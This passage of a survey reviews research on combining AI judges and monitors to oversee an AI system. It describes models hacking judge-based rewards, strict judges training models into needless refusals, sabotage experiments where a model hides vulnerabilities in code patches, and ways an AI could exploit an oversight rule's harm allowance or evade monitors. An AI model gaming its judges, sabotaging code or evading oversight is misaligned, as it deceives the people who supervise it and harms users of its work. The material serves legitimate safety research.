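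They also prove that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. If ten judges all score an answer 9, its quality may be 9, or it may be 3, with every judge scoring it 6 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart without outside evidence.

In their experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded. The small model that wrote the answers was usually wrong, which makes this a weak test of the differences between rules. Averaging five judges beat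 using one by 2.8 percentage points.

The earlier studies disagree about which rule is best. Coste and colleagues got better results from the cautious rules, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging was usually the best or close to it and that taking the minimum was generally worse. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly in small or correlated ensembles because it uses only the lowest score.

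### What newer training runs found

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics. The reward was a model's estimate of whether each answer was correct. When the trained model judged its own answers, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%. But with much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion.

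The researchers then averaged the judgments of four models from different families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result from another study. Models learned to pass a judge more often without becoming more accurate, and their errors also fooled judges from other families. So a monitor that the company keeps out of training may not be an independent check.

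Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An AI judge decided whether each answer was correct. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5. They made the judges strict to teach the models to abstain.

One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of such capitals that it could name before, though none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly. When the rejections were random but led to equally frequent abstention, the model refused to name only 50% of these capitals.

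A majority vote of five judges did little better than one judge. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models then refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Mistakes that followed no pattern had much less effect. If a judge rewarded one wrong answer, the model usually memorized it for that question only.

This kind of adaptation can hide the overseers' mistakes from later audits. Suppose all ten monitors wrongly block a safe way of writing login code, and the AI stops using it. The company then sees no more of these false alarms, so the monitors look more accurate than they are. Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the lost category. They recommend counting a judge's rejections by question type before training, and the model's refusals by question type afterwards.

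A small amount of outside information may prevent the worst failures. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long training run with a single judge, but showed the judge the true answer to 10% of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable. When the judge saw the true answer to only 1%, accuracy declined slightly instead of collapsing. The company could similarly audit a random sample of changes and use the results in the AI's reward. However, checking a change for hidden vulnerabilities is much harder than checking a mathematics answer against a known solution.

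## Limits on the rate of harm, and irreversible harm

An aggregator can have zero regret while harmful code keeps getting through, if all ten monitors miss it or the AI learns to write code that they all misjudge. The company might prefer a direct limit, such as "at most 5% of decisions may cause harm". Overman and Bayati propose *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, a method with such a limit. It requires a *safe baseline action*, meaning a harmless action the company can always take instead, but it doesn't require a good monitor. In the running example, the baseline is to block the change. The loss $\ell_t$ is therefore 1 if the company passes a harmful change and 0 otherwise, so false alarms no longer count.

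### Retreating to the baseline

In each case, the overseen AI proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(a)$, which reflects its own preferences. The baseline $a_0$ is always one of the options. Each of the $N$ overseers then scores every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

$$\Delta(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\right|.$$

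The company takes the action with the highest value of $U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$ and chooses the baseline if there is a tie. At $\lambda=0$, the company takes the AI's preferred action. As $\lambda$ rises, the company rejects more of the actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. The penalty doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so it is as large for an action that every overseer considers much better than the baseline as for one they consider much worse.

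Once the company knows the loss, it updates

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\eta=0.1$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action. The update comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, who used it for problems such as steering a robot among pedestrians.

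The proof that this limits harm is short:

1. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a value at which the penalty cancels any advantage in utility, in every case. Whenever $\lambda$ is at or above $\bar\lambda$, the company takes the baseline action, the loss is zero and $\lambda$ doesn't rise.
2. One update raises $\lambda$ by at most $\eta$. If $\lambda$ starts at or below $\bar\lambda+\eta$, it can therefore never exceed $\bar\lambda+\eta$.
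3. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives $\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1=\eta\,(\text{total loss}-\alpha T)$.
4. Rearranging this and using step 2 gives

$$\text{total loss}\le\alpha T+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_1}{\eta}+1.$$

The bound has no comparator, so premise 3 isn't needed. Premise 4 isn't needed either, because the bound is on the harm in the cases that actually arise, even if the AI chose them in response to the company's decisions.

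The last two terms of the bound are a one-off allowance for the time $\lambda$ takes to reach the right level, and they matter a lot in short runs. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, $\eta$ was 0.1, $\lambda$ started at 0, and its peak averaged 0.82 across runs with a 5% target. If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.82, the allowance is 9.2 harmful actions. Over 100 steps that adds 9.2 percentage points to the target, so the harm rate is guaranteed to be at most 14.2%. Over 10,000 steps the limit is 5.1%. Overman and Bayati show that no better analysis of this update could shrink the allowance by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

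### What the overseers contribute

If all ten overseers give random scores, every proposed action gets a penalty unrelated to whether it is harmful. When harmful changes get through, $\lambda$ rises and the company returns to the baseline more often, until the harm rate falls to the target. The limit holds, but the company is as likely to lose a useful change as a harmful one. Better overseers let it keep more useful changes at the same rate of harm.

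The limit can still fail if the overseers give a harmful change exactly the same scores as the baseline. The penalty is then zero, and no value of $\lambda$ can stop the change. Near-identical scores make the limit much looser. Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and a harmful change has a utility advantage of 1. If its ten scores differ from the baseline's by a total of 2, $\bar\lambda$ is 0.5 and the allowance is 6 harmful changes. If they differ by a total of 0.01, $\bar\lambda$ is 100 and the allowance is 1,001. An AI could therefore weaken the guarantee considerably by learning to write vulnerabilities that the panel can't distinguish from the baseline.

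The company can prevent this by adding an eleventh overseer that always scores the baseline 0 and every other action 1. Those actions then each have a penalty of at least 1, so $\bar\lambda$ is at most 1 and the allowance is at most 11, even if the other ten overseers collude. The company also has to limit the range of the utilities, or the AI could outweigh any penalty by claiming an enormous utility for a harmful change.

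### A target that works like an allowance

The update lowers $\lambda$ after every harmless action, so the company becomes less and less cautious until an action causes harm. Overman and Bayati's proof about the allowance uses an example with only two actions, the baseline and a harmful action that the AI prefers. $\lambda$ rises until the company switches to the baseline, then falls until the company takes the harmful action again. With a 5% target, the company takes the harmful action about once every 20 steps indefinitely, even though it has already seen that the action is harmful.

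The method controls an average, so it doesn't guarantee that individual decisions improve. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about a family of related methods, in which the average gradient of the loss tends to zero but the individual gradients may not.

An AI could also save up its allowance. If the target is 1% and the AI behaves well for 9,000 changes, $\lambda$ falls by $90\eta$, and it takes about 90 harmful changes in a row to bring it back up. If $\lambda$ becomes negative, the rule rewards actions for differing from the baseline. In their coding experiment, Overman and Bayati prevent this by never letting $\lambda$ fall below zero. The limit then applies to every stretch of consecutive changes, each with an allowance of at most $\bar\lambda/\eta+1$.

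The company also has to choose a target that suits the problem. Only 1% of the changes in the running example are harmful, so the company could pass every change and still meet a 5% target. A target of 0.1% permits ten harmful changes in 10,000, plus an allowance of up to 11 with the extra overseer.

#### Late, partial or wrong feedback

Late feedback weakens the limit. If the company learns about each harm up to $D$ changes later, the limit rises by at most $D$ harmful changes. In the last example, a delay of only 21 changes could double the harm.

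The company can also audit a random 5% of the changes it passes and count each harm it finds as 20. An audit can then raise $\lambda$ by up to $20\eta$ at once, so the allowance for the expected number of harmful changes grows by about 19. For a 0.1% target and the extra overseer, the expected total is at most about 40 out of 100, though the total in a single run can be higher.

If the auditor can't recognize a certain kind of vulnerability, the company never raises $\lambda$ in response to it, and the bound doesn't limit how often it gets through.

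### Harmful patches on SWE-bench

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from public repositories. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, a medium one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a vulnerability in the thorough patch. Claude Opus 4.6 had designed a plausible-looking vulnerability for each problem. The quick patch was never sabotaged and served as the baseline.

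The ten overseers were separate calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Each saw the patch and four random files from the repository, and scored how suspicious the patch looked. A patch's utility depended only on how many steps the agent was allowed to spend on it, so the thorough patch always started with an advantage.

The last column in this table is calculated from Overman and Bayati's figures and isn't part of their results. It is for a policy that ignores the overseers and chooses at random between the quick patch and the thorough patch, using the thorough patch just often enough to produce the same rate of harm.

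| Rule | Harmful patches | Problems solved | Solved by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed near or below its target, as the theorem predicts. But the panel did better than the coin by only one to four problems out of 300, which could easily be chance. If the overseers had recognized every sabotaged patch, the company could have used the thorough patch whenever it was safe and the quick one otherwise. That would have solved about 19.7% of the problems with no harmful patches, assuming sabotage doesn't affect whether a patch solves the problem. The real panel solved that many only when 21% of the chosen patches were harmful.

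Another simple alternative, besides the coin, is to always choose the medium patches. They were never sabotaged either, so this would also have caused no harm. The published results don't show how many problems it would have solved.

Overman and Bayati describe these results as weaker overseers constraining a stronger agent, but the retreat to a safe patch could have produced the same harm rates without much help from the overseers. Their other tests fit this second explanation. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5% target, the harm rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. With a 10% target, four ways of choosing the baseline gave harm rates between 9.8% and 11.1%.

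An earlier version of the experiment shows the downside of retreating to the baseline, which here meant deferring instead of attempting a full solution. The agent tried to sabotage 30% of the problems. With a 5% target, the method stopped 79% of the sabotage attempts but deferred on 66% of the problems. With a 20% target, it deferred on only 21% but stopped just 33% of the attempts.

#### Compared with an adaptive majority vote

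The researchers also compared their method with a majority vote that adjusts to experience. Each overseer accepts a patch if its score is above a threshold, and the company keeps refitting the threshold to past results so that the harm rate matches the target. Both methods came close to the target when the rate of sabotage was constant. The researchers then raised it from 20% to 80% for the middle hundred problems:

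| Target | Method | First 100 problems | Middle 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Calibrated Collective Oversight | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | Adaptive majority vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 15% | Calibrated Collective Oversight | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15% | Adaptive majority vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

The majority vote adapted slowly because its threshold depended on the whole history, and the new attacks were at first only a small part of that history. Calibrated Collective Oversight raises $\lambda$ after each harmful patch, no matter how long the history is.

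### Ethical violations in text games

The second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which a player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games ten times each, for 100 steps each time. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers each looked for a different kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations.

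| Rule | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, a 15% target cut violations by about 40% with no loss of reward. In the second, every target reduced the reward substantially. The results are again better than randomly mixing the baseline with unrestricted play would suggest. In *Pendragon Rising*, a mix with 8.2% violations would earn about 301 points if rewards mixed in the same proportion, compared with the method's 332. But rewards in a story may not mix that way, and they varied a lot between runs.

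This test gives the company information it would rarely have. In separate calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available action, and the researchers used these counts to choose the baseline. A company with such counts could rule out the worst actions before the AI took them. The same model supplied the losses, so the reported violation rates depend on its judgment.

### When there is no safe baseline

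Blocking a change is usually safe, but not if the change is an urgent security fix. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a database could also do more damage than letting it finish. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that a safe decision isn't guaranteed to exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the field. Their theorem allows for some delay. If the system needs up to $K$ steps to become safe, as a moving robot might, the allowance in the bound includes $K$ instead of 1.

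Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a baseline can be hard to specify, that true labels are often rare or come from another fallible judge, and that an experiment with deliberate sabotage can't replace measurements of harm in real use. They consider their method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions.

Setting the target to zero doesn't solve that last problem. $\lambda$ then never falls, so the total number of harmful actions stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. With the extra overseer from before, that limit is 11. The company can rule out even the first harmful action by starting with $\lambda=\bar\lambda$, but then it always takes the baseline action and gets no useful work from the AI.

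### When one mistake is too many

Premise 5 is that the company can recover from any single mistake. Without it, a low average rate of harm gives little assurance of safety. Suppose each change the company passes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning harm the company can't repair. The chance of getting through 10,000 changes without a catastrophe is then only 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the company needs a risk of about one in a million per change.

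Plaut and colleagues build this into the objective. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on case $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of these numbers. The learner can ask a *mentor*, such as a careful human reviewer, what to do before it acts. Its regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's decision})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{learner's decision}).$$

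This total has to approach zero as $T$ grows. The usual no-regret standard is far weaker because it requires only the average to approach zero. A learner can meet that standard while causing $\sqrt T$ more catastrophes than its comparator, which is 100 more in 10,000 cases.

The learner must also become self-sufficient, so the share of cases on which it asks the mentor must approach zero. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers, and it never observes the risks themselves. A company can see whether a change caused a catastrophe, but not how likely one was.

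#### Why a few questions aren't enough

In general, a learner can't both ask its mentor about only a vanishing share of cases and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if it asks this rarely, its chance of causing a catastrophe tends to 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

The proof divides the cases into many kinds. For each kind, one of two decisions is right, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other kinds. Suppose 10,000 changes fall evenly into 1,000 kinds and the company asks about 100 of the kinds. It has to guess for the other 900, so it makes about 4,500 wrong decisions. In the proof's construction, each wrong decision carries an average 1 in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one is about 32%.

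Now suppose there are a million changes of 10,000 kinds, and the company asks about 1,000 kinds. The average wrong decision is a tenth as risky, but there are 100 times as many of them, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

#### When asking for help works

The result is much better if the mentor's decisions follow a pattern that an ordinary online learning algorithm could learn. A simple example is a list of ten policies (rules for deciding every case), one of which always agrees with the mentor. Halving would then make at most three mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' result also covers certain infinite classes of policies.

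Their algorithm has two parts:

1. It runs Hedge over the possible policies and learns from questions that it asks the mentor at random times.
2. Before acting on Hedge's decision, it checks whether the mentor has made the same decision in a similar case. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

Hedge limits how many wrong decisions the learner makes, and the second part of the argument limits the danger of each one. It relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, using the mentor's decision from case $x'$ in case $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the right decision for $x$, by at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases. If the learner copies the mentor's decision from a very similar case and it turns out to be wrong, it is therefore only slightly more dangerous than the right one.

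If $n$ numbers describe each case, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, with further logarithmic factors. For 10,000 cases, leaving out these factors and constants, the rates are:

| Numbers describing each case | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,200 |
| 3 | 27% | 5,200 |
| 10 | 64% | 8,000 |

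A realistic description of a code change would need far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give the company a useful limit over 10,000 changes.

#### What this requires of AI overseers

An ordinary AI monitor can't be the mentor. Monitor B misses five of the 100 harmful changes, and if any of those five could be catastrophic, doing as well as Monitor B doesn't protect against catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor that is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

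The company could instead use its ten monitors as the list of policies and a human reviewer as the mentor. The theorem then requires one monitor to agree with the reviewer on every change. This is the strictest form of premise 3, since a low loss is no longer enough.

The company also needs a reliable way to tell when a change is unfamiliar. Replacing "<" with "<=" can make safe code vulnerable, so two changes with nearly identical text may carry very different risks. Plaut and colleagues reply that the cases can be described in any way that satisfies local generalization, and that the learner only has to measure distances between them. But an AI hiding a vulnerability will try to make its code resemble changes the reviewer has already approved.

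### Doing well as well as avoiding disaster

If the system also has to do useful work, it must do more than avoid catastrophe. An untried action could lead to a permanently good state or a permanently bad one, and without help the learner can't tell which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a regret bound for a learner that can ask for help, but only when there is a finite list of possible environments, each with a finite number of states.

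*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to infinitely many states. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, where each faces the situations its own actions lead to. This avoids the problem described in premise 4, that ordinary regret places the comparator in situations the learner created.

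The algorithm is the same kind as before, so the new result comes from the proof. The learner and the mentor start in the same state, and as long as the learner's actions lead to the same states as the mentor's, it is no worse off than the mentor. If their states diverge, the learner might lose everything it could have earned afterwards, which is at most $T$. The earlier result makes the total chance of divergence small, and multiplying that chance by $T$ gives a bound that grows more slowly than $T$.

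Regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again with logarithmic factors. For 10,000 steps, this power of $T$ is about 1,000 if one number describes each state and 6,600 if ten do. The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs heavy computation and, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They expect an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the learner would no longer have to explore everything by asking.

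### Learning without a mentor

A company with a safe baseline but no mentor can decline to act in unfamiliar cases. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that can either abstain in each case, which always earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar cases, and its reward changes at a limited rate as cases become less familiar. When the system abstains, it doesn't learn what the policy would have earned.

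Trying the policy even once, without first checking how familiar the case is, can provably have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every option at least once. But caution can also lead to large regret if every case is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and following the policy either gains 1 in every case or loses 9,999 in every case. One trial would show which is true but might lose 9,999, while never trying might mean giving up 10,000, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

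Between these extremes, their algorithm tries the policy only in cases close enough to familiar ones, and stops using it where the evidence already shows that the policy does harm. The algorithm's average regret tends to zero if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. However, the experience it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a case. The assumption of a fixed distribution would also fail for an AI that adapts to its overseers.

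#### Telling agents to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of abstention with 12 language models. The models worked through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. For example, a user might ask a model to give Alice Smith access to a building without specifying which Alice Smith they meant.

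A language model rated safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Telling them they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety before | Safety with firm instructions | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness with firm instructions | Tasks quit |
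|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most tasks and lose almost no helpfulness, partly because it hadn't been very helpful on them to begin with. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how often an agent still did something irreversible.

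Quitting this way depends on the agent's own judgment and cooperation. An AI trying to slip a vulnerability past its reviewers has no reason to quit, so the company would have to let the overseers decide when to stop it.
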